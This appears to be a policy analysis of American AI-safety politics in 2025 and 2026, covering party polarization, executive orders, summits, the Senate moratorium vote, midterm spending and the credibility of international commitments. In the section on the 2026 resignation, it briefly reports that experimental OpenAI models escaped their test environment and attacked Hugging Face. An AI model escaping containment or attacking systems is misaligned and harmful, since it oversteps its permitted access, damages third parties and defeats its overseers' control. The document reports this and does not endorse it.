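The general public did not become calmer after the remark. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a poll, released on 22 September, in which 39% of Americans thought AI was harming society, up from 36% a month earlier. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

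### Compared with climate change

Republicans and Democrats are much less divided on AI than on climate change. In the spring of 2026, 31% of Republicans wanted more federal action on the climate, 56 points lower than the share of Democrats. About twice as many Republicans want stricter rules on AI, so a Republican politician can support such rules without defying most of the party's voters.

Early in 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about the dangers of technology in general. Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to be concerned that a technology would end the human race (46% against 37%), but 36 points more likely to be concerned about its effect on the environment (75% against 39%). Even environmental worries divide the parties less when they are about AI. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University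 of Chicago, asked about the environmental impact of several industries in 2025. The party gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

However, AI may be dividing the public faster than climate change did. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate grew from 4 points in 1997 to 24 in 2007. On AI and extinction, liberals went from 3 points less concerned than conservatives to 17 points more concerned in about three years. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in speed, because liberals and conservatives usually disagree more than Democrats and Republicans do. Still, many of the AI gaps are now about as large as the climate gap was in the early and mid-2000s, shortly before it reached 41 points.

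### Why agreement might not last

Democrats and Republicans also agreed about global warming in 1997, before they learned their leaders' positions. People who have thought little about a subject can still answer a pollster, but they may not know their party leaders' positions or care enough to defend their answer.

Until recently, few voters treated AI as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two top issues. According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 21% in October. Even in October, far more (61%) chose the cost of living.

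Republican support for rules has so far held up despite that increase in attention, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But in September, 42% of Republican likely voters still had no opinion of Trump's AI policy. As they learn more about it, they could shift their views on AI toward his, as in the party cue experiments, or decide that he is wrong. On both climate and abortion, voters took years to follow their politicians, so a few weeks of polling after a single remark cannot show which is more likely.

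Agreement on a general question may also disappear once there is a particular bill. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. "More regulation" could mean either policy, and the rules could be national or international. Republicans are wary of foreign regulators. Anderson and Bishop found that 33% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% of Democrats.

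The gap in strong concern is a particular problem for a mass movement. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. If there were as many Republicans as Democrats, Democrats would make up nearly two thirds of the very concerned partisans. A movement that recruited the most worried people would therefore draw most of its partisan members from the Democrats, even if it favoured neither party.

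## Why did the United States retreat on AI safety in 2025 without a divided public?

In 2025 the United States dropped or weakened most of its federal commitments on AI safety, while Republican and Democratic voters were about equally worried about AI. President Biden had made the domestic commitments by executive order, and the international ones were voluntary, so a new president could end them without a vote in Congress. But in July 2025, Senate Republicans joined Democrats in refusing to stop states from regulating AI.

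### The end of Biden's order

Only a small part of Biden's October 2023 order put duties on AI companies, requiring developers of powerful models to test them and report to the government. For this part, Biden relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on defence supply, according to the law firm Covington (2023).

Much of the rest of the order (White House, 2023) consisted of instructions to federal agencies rather than promises to other countries. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Agencies that fund biology research had to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

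Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 items, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening statement of purpose, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

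The companies' duty to report under Biden's order ended at once, but the agencies' work took longer to undo. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order. They had to suspend, revise or cancel whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance" and write a new action plan within 180 days.

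### The refusal in Paris

In February, governments met in Paris for the third in a series of AI summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, had centered on safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the French hosts had already shifted the focus to investment and adoption.

Vice President J.D. Vance went further, telling the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and offering to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. But he added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

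About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson complained that it was too vague about global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. The two governments apparently had opposite objections to how the text handled international governance.

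The declaration was not binding. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories list priorities such as wider access to AI, praise the earlier summits for their work on safety and note the voluntary commitments made there. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to sign because the text was so weak. The United States therefore gave up no protection against a dangerous model by refusing. But the refusal showed other governments that the new administration would not join even a non-binding statement.

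### A new name for the safety institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit to study and test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

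The center kept much of the institute's practical work. It would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to assess foreign systems and resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. Lutnick's statement covers the deliberate misuse of AI but does not mention people losing control of it, the other main route to catastrophe.

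MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies both parties for AI safeguards and had reason to stress what survived. But the center did keep convening an international network of safety institutes. It was vulnerable because a commerce secretary could rewrite its purpose by press release. A year later, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would establish such a center in law.

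### From the action plan to New Delhi

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Two weeks later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Asian and Pacific ministers that the plan's aims were for the United States to remain the leader in AI and become "the global partner of choice" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). The plan was a strategy for the government, so it promised other countries nothing about safety. Its international section was about partnerships, and in a July order Trump set out to spread American AI technology and standards around the world.

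In September Kratsios told a United Nations Security Council debate on AI that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI. UN members had agreed in 2024 to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, which were meant for discussion and gathering evidence and had no power to limit anyone's models. In Paris the administration had declined a single text, but Kratsios was now ruling out a whole kind of agreement. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

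Kratsios also called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'" ideological fixations, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He was grouping AI catastrophe with causes that many Republicans already associated with the left. Critics of a mass movement fear that activists will create this association by marching alongside other campaigns, but Kratsios, a senior official, made it before any large movement on AI risk existed.

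The American position softened a little at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where the United States signed the declaration along with China, the European Union and dozens of others. But in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and argued that a focus on "speculative risks" would hold back competition and shut out developing countries.

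Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. Washington's signature on the summit declaration is weak evidence of a return to safety, because the declaration is mainly about spreading AI's benefits. TIME noted that the summit's separate "frontier AI commitments" did not overtly mention earlier attempts at coordination.

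### Why the policy changed

Biden's order stood until he left office, and Trump revoked it the same day. The change of president therefore explains the timing, but not why Trump wanted to revoke the order.

The United States retreated partly because some influential people on the right already disliked the phrase "AI safety". Before the 2024 election, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described how companies had added filters to stop chatbots from producing hate speech and falsehoods, and how clumsy filters had convinced many conservatives that AI was "woke". Elon Musk led an effort to redefine AI safety as removing such limits. Researchers had first used the phrase for the danger of extinction, but now it also suggested censorship, the word Lutnick later used. So leaders had begun to divide over the phrase while voters still agreed about the danger.

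Trump's election cannot explain the whole shift, because other governments were shifting too. France had dropped safety as the summit's theme, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris meeting. A Democratic president might also have talked more about investment in 2025, but probably would not have revoked Biden's order.

Industry had access and a motive. The investor David Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI, and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" that matched the business lobby's goals. This shows that the companies and the administration agreed, but not that the companies changed anyone's mind. A president who opposed regulation in general might have done the same without their help.

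The administration most often cited competition, saying America had to win a race. That could explain why it would not put costs on its own companies. But it doesn't explain well why the administration refused to sign the Paris declaration, which would have placed almost no burden on the United States and which China signed. Biden had also faced competition from China when he issued his order.

Few voters ranked AI among the country's main problems in 2025, so Trump could ignore the majority that wanted stronger rules without much fear of losing votes. Campaigners for a mass movement can reasonably cite this, since revoking the order might have lost him support if many Republicans had cared strongly about testing frontier models. But public concern protects a policy only if some of it comes from voters the president needs. Trump has revoked climate policies that millions of people cared about,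 because most of those people were not Republicans.

All of these motives could take effect quickly because Biden's commitments rested on executive action. Trump could revoke an order with a signature, but to repeal a law on testing he would have needed majorities in both houses of Congress, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Trump's own federal steps on AI in 2025, as listed in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025), are also all executive actions, so a successor could cancel them as easily.

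In 2026, however, Trump used the same power to sign an order that sets up voluntary government oversight of frontier models. Some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The Senate vote on state laws

While the White House was cancelling federal rules, its allies in Congress tried to stop the states from making their own. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed it as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill, apparently without some members noticing it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the moratorium.

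Under the Senate version of the moratorium, states that regulated AI would lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with them all (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

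Populist conservatives were central to the opposition. They are nationalists who distrust large corporations, and they often clash with the technology investors in Trump's coalition. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance that ran from Bernie Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was among the first to demand that the Senate remove the provision. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, organised a letter with 16 other Republican governors. In Texas, the Republican state senator Angela Paxton feared losing a child-protection law she had just helped to pass.

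Shortly before the vote, Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and spared some child safety laws and a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Bannon and others then contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and she withdrew from the deal. Her stated reason, quoted by MeriTalk, was that the text could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

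Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed removing the moratorium altogether. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

That margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose, and Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media noted that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Republicans held 53 seats, and Woolf names three Republicans who had rebelled, Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If every Democrat had joined them, the Senate would have split 50 to 50, one vote short of removing the moratorium, and Blackburn could have supplied that vote. The bill itself then passed 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy.

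Even so, the vote suggests that industry does not always get what it wants from Republicans. The companies did well when a sympathetic president could act alone, but lost when they needed legislators who also had to answer to governors, parents and conservative broadcasters. A lobbyist for AI safeguards told Woolf the vote was the technology industry's first such defeat in recent memory.

After the moratorium failed, Cruz tried to make it a partisan issue. He blamed its defeat on China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted "woke AI", but did not mention the Republican governors and legislators who had opposed it. By then, prominent conservatives had already signalled to their supporters that they opposed the moratorium.

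Most of the opponents talked about children, musicians and the right of states to make their own laws. Few were defending rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, although some religious conservatives objected to building anything that might surpass human beings. The Republican governors endorsed Trump's vision of American AI dominance. Their states' rights argument would not help an international agreement on frontier AI, since Washington would have to apply the same limits in every state.

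### The order against state laws

In December 2025 Trump pursued much the same goal without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an executive order, so it could not repeal state laws. Trump told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. He also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered "onerous". States with laws on that list would lose some broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

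Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, a measure like the one the Senate had just refused to pass. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. The child safety exemption addressed an objection that Blackburn, Paxton and a group of bereaved parents had raised before the Senate vote. Laws on testing frontier models were not exempt, so the administration could try to win back some of the populists while still overriding the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk. The exemptions applied only to the proposed law and did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

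The order showed that the 99–1 vote gave state laws only partial protection. They stayed in force unless a court struck them down or a state gave way to keep its grants, so they were much harder to remove than Biden's order. But governors now had to weigh each new rule against a possible lawsuit and a loss of federal money, so the president could discourage state rules even though he couldn't abolish them.

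### Whether a divided public would have made it worse

The United States retreated on AI safety in 2025 without a mass movement, strong public attention to the issue or a partisan split among voters. This weakens the case for keeping AI risk out of public debate. Biden's executive order was one of the main results of a decade of elite persuasion, and it lasted less than 15 months. Foreign governments had reason to doubt American promises on AI well before the American public divided over them.

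Sorting could still make cancellation more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a new president cancels the other party's AI commitments half the time when the public is unsorted and 80% of the time when it is sorted. A single cancellation under an unsorted public is consistent with those figures. It shows only that the chance of cancellation without sorting is not close to zero.

The Senate vote is a reason to think that a partisan divide among voters would have mattered. Republican governors and senators could oppose the moratorium and still present themselves as loyal to Trump because their voters did not regard AI rules as a Democratic cause. Governor Sanders even called the result a win for the president's bill. The same bill cut clean energy credits, although they had benefited Republican states. If Republican voters had seen AI rules as they saw climate policy, Blackburn would have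 risked much more by abandoning the compromise, and the moratorium might have become law.

A public divided by party could also have made the retreat harder to reverse. Trump signed the Delhi declaration and later set up voluntary oversight of frontier models without having to explain to his supporters why he was adopting the other party's cause.

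## Are the parties taking opposite sides on AI?

In 2026, Democratic politicians began campaigning against AI companies and data centers, while Republicans disagreed with one another and often with President Trump. Neither party has made preventing an AI catastrophe its own cause. Trump came closest to dividing the parties on this issue when he called the danger a hoax, but two weeks later he was promoting voluntary safety commitments.

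### The resignation that drew attention

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. His post accusing the laboratories of gambling with people's lives passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

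Other researchers had given much the same warning to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that most Americans had turned against data centers in the meantime, so Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. Another is an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show how likely extinction is.

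Recent events also made the warning easier to believe. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Evan Hubinger, who had publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

This surge began with one employee's post, six weeks before the national walkout, so a mass movement did not cause it. AI risk would probably still have become prominent before the midterm elections if campaigners had kept their movement small.

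The first reactions did not follow party lines. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried a year earlier to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, promoted the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee advanced models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

By mid-September some Republicans had gone further than Cruz. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said AI development must slow down so that government could catch up (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Josh Hawley was investigating existential risk. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium but wanted a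 summit with Trump and the heads of the AI laboratories.

Democrats agreed that AI was an urgent issue but disagreed about what to do. Barack Obama was privately urging them to make it a top priority. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee.

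### Trump's hoax remark

On 14 September Trump published six posts attacking fears about AI. In one he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He called the idea even wilder than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026), and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) argues that Trump was rewriting a complex debate in the "partisan grammar" of his movement.

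This was the kind of party cue that critics of a mass movement fear. But Trump was responding mainly to company executives, not to protesters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development two days earlier, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Altman said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Trump asked why business leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them.

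Trump's adviser David Sacks had long blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Donors are equally open to that charge whether they fund quiet persuasion or marches.

### From the hoax remark to the auditors

On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". The one-page accord has "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

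A few days later, Trump announced a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

In an interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast after the midterms, Trump said he did not mind guardrails and was willing to work with Democrats on them. He also said he did not want rules to leave the United States far behind China, and he did not say which safeguards he would accept. Reuters presented this as a sign of openness in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

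The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It is to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

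### Did public pressure change Trump's position?

The timing fits that explanation. Trump dismissed the danger at the height of the surge in attention, seven weeks before an election, and his stance was hurting his party. Leubsdorf (2026), in *Trump's adamant AI stance*, called it another "albatross" for Republicans. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a Trump supporter in a tight race, had reversed himself and urged regulators to stop issuing new permits for data centers.

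But several other pressures pushed in the same direction. The hacking incidents could have worried officials regardless of the polls. The companies' leaders were asking for oversight, and *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that they were preparing for a Democratic Congress, which gave them another reason to sign. By the time Trump offered to work with Democrats, they had won control of Congress, so he needed their votes for any new law.

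Trump's position had also changed less than the contrast between "hoax" and "guardrails" suggests. He had signed an order on AI oversight in June, three months before Coxon resigned. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reports that on 13 September, the day before the hoax posts, he said guardrails could be added. At the accord's signing he also backed a rapid expansion of data centers, the part of the AI industry that voters opposed most visibly.

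Only accounts from inside the White House could show what persuaded Trump. On present evidence, public pressure probably helped to change his tone and may have led to the accord sooner, but it did not produce a binding rule. Advocates of a mass movement can still take some encouragement, because greater public attention to AI did not make Trump more hostile to safety measures over the following three months, although the simplest version of the worry predicts that it would.

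### Possible presidential candidates

Democrats who may run for president in 2028 are talking about technology much more than they did at the start of 2026. The research firm Upswing analysed nearly 30,000 posts on X from 21 of them, and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who hold office, all published between 1 January and 15 October 2026. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in the press releases (Mills and Curi, 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*). Technology became the second most common topic in the releases, after jobs and the economy.

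These figures measure attention to technology in general, not agreement on AI policy. The topics mentioned most were data centers and banning phones in schools, and a phone ban has little to do with frontier AI. Reset Tech, which commissioned the analysis, campaigns for technology regulation. Its American director said that both parties once had an equal chance to claim AI as an issue, but that Democrats were now "taking a meaningful advantage".

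Republicans have a harder choice, because many of their voters worry about AI and their president promotes it. Some have distanced themselves from Trump on the issue, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who has been among the most vocal supporters of state regulation. If a candidate like him won the 2028 nomination, the party's message on AI could change again before most of its voters had learned the current one.

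### What the money did in the midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November were the first general election in which AI groups spent heavily. They spent through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million, from a different tracker.

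The groups fell into three camps:

| Groups | Main backers | Aim | General election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding the states | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier AI, supported by both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
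| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Democratic donors, AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Make AI companies' money a liability for candidates who accept it | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Public First and the populist groups in the bottom row together spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side, so the contest was not simply between a rich industry and its poorer critics. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, which is separate from the polling firm of the same name.

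Public First tried to keep AI safety out of party conflict by running one committee for each party. Among the candidates it backed, Gage names four Democrats who won, four Republicans who lost and one Republican who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whose main opponent was an independent. By contrast, the populist groups' organisers, who include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, want Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI companies.

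The year's most expensive AI contest was a June primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so a candidate's views on safety made less difference than one might expect from the spending.

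### Why the Democratic wave obscures the results

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so most Republicans in close races were in danger whatever they thought about AI. The populist groups' record of 11 wins from 11 covers only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

Suppose each of the ten had an 80% chance of losing without the groups' money. If the races were independent, all ten would lose about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). If the national mood decided every race together, all ten would lose 80% of the time. Real elections fall between those extremes, so a perfect record in a wave year is weak evidence that attacking AI money works. The wave is a weaker explanation for the loss of the one Democratic target, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, but he is a single case.

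Groups can also improve their records by choosing races they expect to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In Ohio, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to help Husted, who lost, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI in that race.

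In several contests, party predicted the result better than a candidate's backers or views on AI did. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost. Rogers also lost in Michigan. He had called for a slowdown but still received about $1 million in support from a group friendly to the AI industry. To measure the effect of a safety position, researchers would have to compare similar candidates of the same party who differed on AI.

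The election results could still hurt a campaign that wants support from both parties, because donors and politicians may draw lessons from them even if the wave caused them. After 2026, safety donors have more Democratic than Republican allies in Congress, and Republicans have seen that most of the candidates the safety network backed lost despite its money.

Local votes on data centers are easier to interpret because the measures had no candidates or party labels. The industry lost 40 of 41 measures across ten states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, which Trump carried in all three of his presidential elections, so many Republicans probably voted against the industry too.

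### Which cause a party is adopting

A voter can oppose a data center because of electricity bills or noise and have no view about extinction, while another who fears extinction can want the data centers built in the United States rather than in China. Election results and candidates' messages mostly reflect concerns like bills and noise.

Of the two parties, Democrats are more clearly adopting criticism of AI companies. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that House Democrats have drafted a resolution against bailing the companies out if an AI "bubble" bursts, and that anger at data centers helped the party win in November. But politicians in both parties have acted against data centers. Although New York was the only state to have passed a moratorium by late October, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of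 Pennsylvania, both moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction.

The main proposals on catastrophic AI risk still come from both parties or from politicians at odds with their own leaders. The FRONTIER Act and the plan by Thune and Klobuchar have support from both parties. The strictest proposal, from Sanders and Casar on the left, does not represent the Democratic leadership. Basu nevertheless thought in September that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, because even a bipartisan bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

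A Democratic president elected on anger at AI companies could therefore take office having made promises about electricity bills and bailouts, but none about limits on frontier AI that other countries would also accept. Republicans could also start to treat the two causes as one, as Trump already has by describing a single "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers". If Republican voters come to see warnings about catastrophe as part of a Democratic campaign against the industry, Thune and Hawley will find it harder to act on those warnings.

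## How does polarization weaken a country's promises abroad?

Researchers have generally found that democracies keep international promises better than autocracies do, even though democracies change their leaders every few years. The usual explanation is that voters, legislatures and opposition parties restrain leaders, but these restraints weaken when the parties are polarized. Polarization does the most damage to new agreements that a president makes without the other party's support, and less to alliances that both parties have supported for decades.

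### Why other countries believe democracies

Scholars credit democracies with three advantages in foreign affairs, which Myrick calls stability, credibility and reliability. Stability means that foreign policy changes little when a new government takes office. Credibility means that adversaries can believe a democracy's threats and other signals. Reliability means that a democracy keeps its commitments to allies.

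Myrick's doctoral thesis, *Partisan polarization and international politics* (2021), traces these advantages to two kinds of restraint on leaders. Vertical restraints come from voters, who can remove a leader at the next election. Horizontal restraints come from legislatures, courts and opposition parties, which can block a leader's plans or expose a bluff.

Foreign policy is stable partly because the main parties want similar things abroad, so an election changes little. As the parties move apart, a candidate can win support by promising to reverse the incumbent's foreign policy, as Donald Trump did in 2016 and Joe Biden did in 2020.

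A president's credibility abroad depends on the opposition sometimes agreeing with the president. An opposition party can gain from criticising a foolish threat, so an adversary has reason to take a threat seriously when that party supports it. If the opposition attacks whatever the president does, the adversary learns nothing from its criticism.

Polarization makes a country's promises less reliable because voters stop punishing their own side for breaking them. In Myrick's experiment with imaginary crises under Harris or Trump, strong partisans were the most likely to judge a response by the president's party. A president whose supporters think this way can abandon a predecessor's agreement without losing many of their votes. A divided Congress is also less able to intervene.

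The political scientist Kenneth Schultz made a similar argument in *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), which the Niskanen Center summarised as four problems. Presidents find it harder to get support from both parties for risky steps such as treaties. The parties draw different lessons from failures, so the country learns less from them. Allies and adversaries expect policy to swing when the other party takes office. Foreign governments can also interfere in American politics more easily, because the party that benefits has a reason to play down what happened. This last problem could affect any agreement that relies on detecting cheating, since the parties might disagree about whether the other country had cheated.

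Myrick notes that foreign policy divides the parties in the United States less than it does those in South Korea, Taiwan or Israel. In *An Interview with Rachel Myrick*, published by The U.S.-China Perception Monitor, she added that some of the feared effects of polarization had not fully appeared.

### From treaties to executive agreements

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a president needs votes from the other party. When the parties are far apart, opposition senators have less reason to give a president a success, and 34 of them are enough to block a treaty.

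A president who expects to lose that vote can make an executive agreement instead. Congress approves some of these by simple majority, as it does with many trade deals, but presidents make others on their own authority. A president can also make a political commitment that is not legally binding. In a book, Peake examined 1,000 treaties and more than 3,000 executive agreements from 1949 to 2020. Peake concluded that partisan polarization had made the treaty process unworkable and that the agreements presidents now reach alone are far weaker.

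Polarization has not made treaty ratification unworkable. In 2022 the Senate voted 95–1 to admit Finland and Sweden to NATO. It also voted 69–27 for the Kigali Amendment, a climate treaty that phases down the chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Twenty-one Republicans supported it, and American chemical companies, which made the replacements, had lobbied for it. So even a climate treaty can pass if an industry with influence in both parties wants it.

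Executive agreements are easier to leave than treaties. A president can make one without the other party's consent, so that party's leaders can later reject it without contradicting themselves. Congress has often passed no law to carry the agreement out, so a successor doesn't need Congress to repeal one. If the agreement is only a political commitment, leaving may not break international law.

The legal difference is smaller than it looks, because presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate. Treaties probably last longer partly because only agreements with broad support can become treaties. A bitterly contested agreement that got through the Senate would not be as well protected, since the next president could still withdraw and please most of their own party.

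### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama made the deal as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty.

Four months before the deal, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They noted that most of them would remain in office long after Obama left in January 2017. They wrote that a deal Congress had not approved would be only an executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister dismissed the letter as propaganda.

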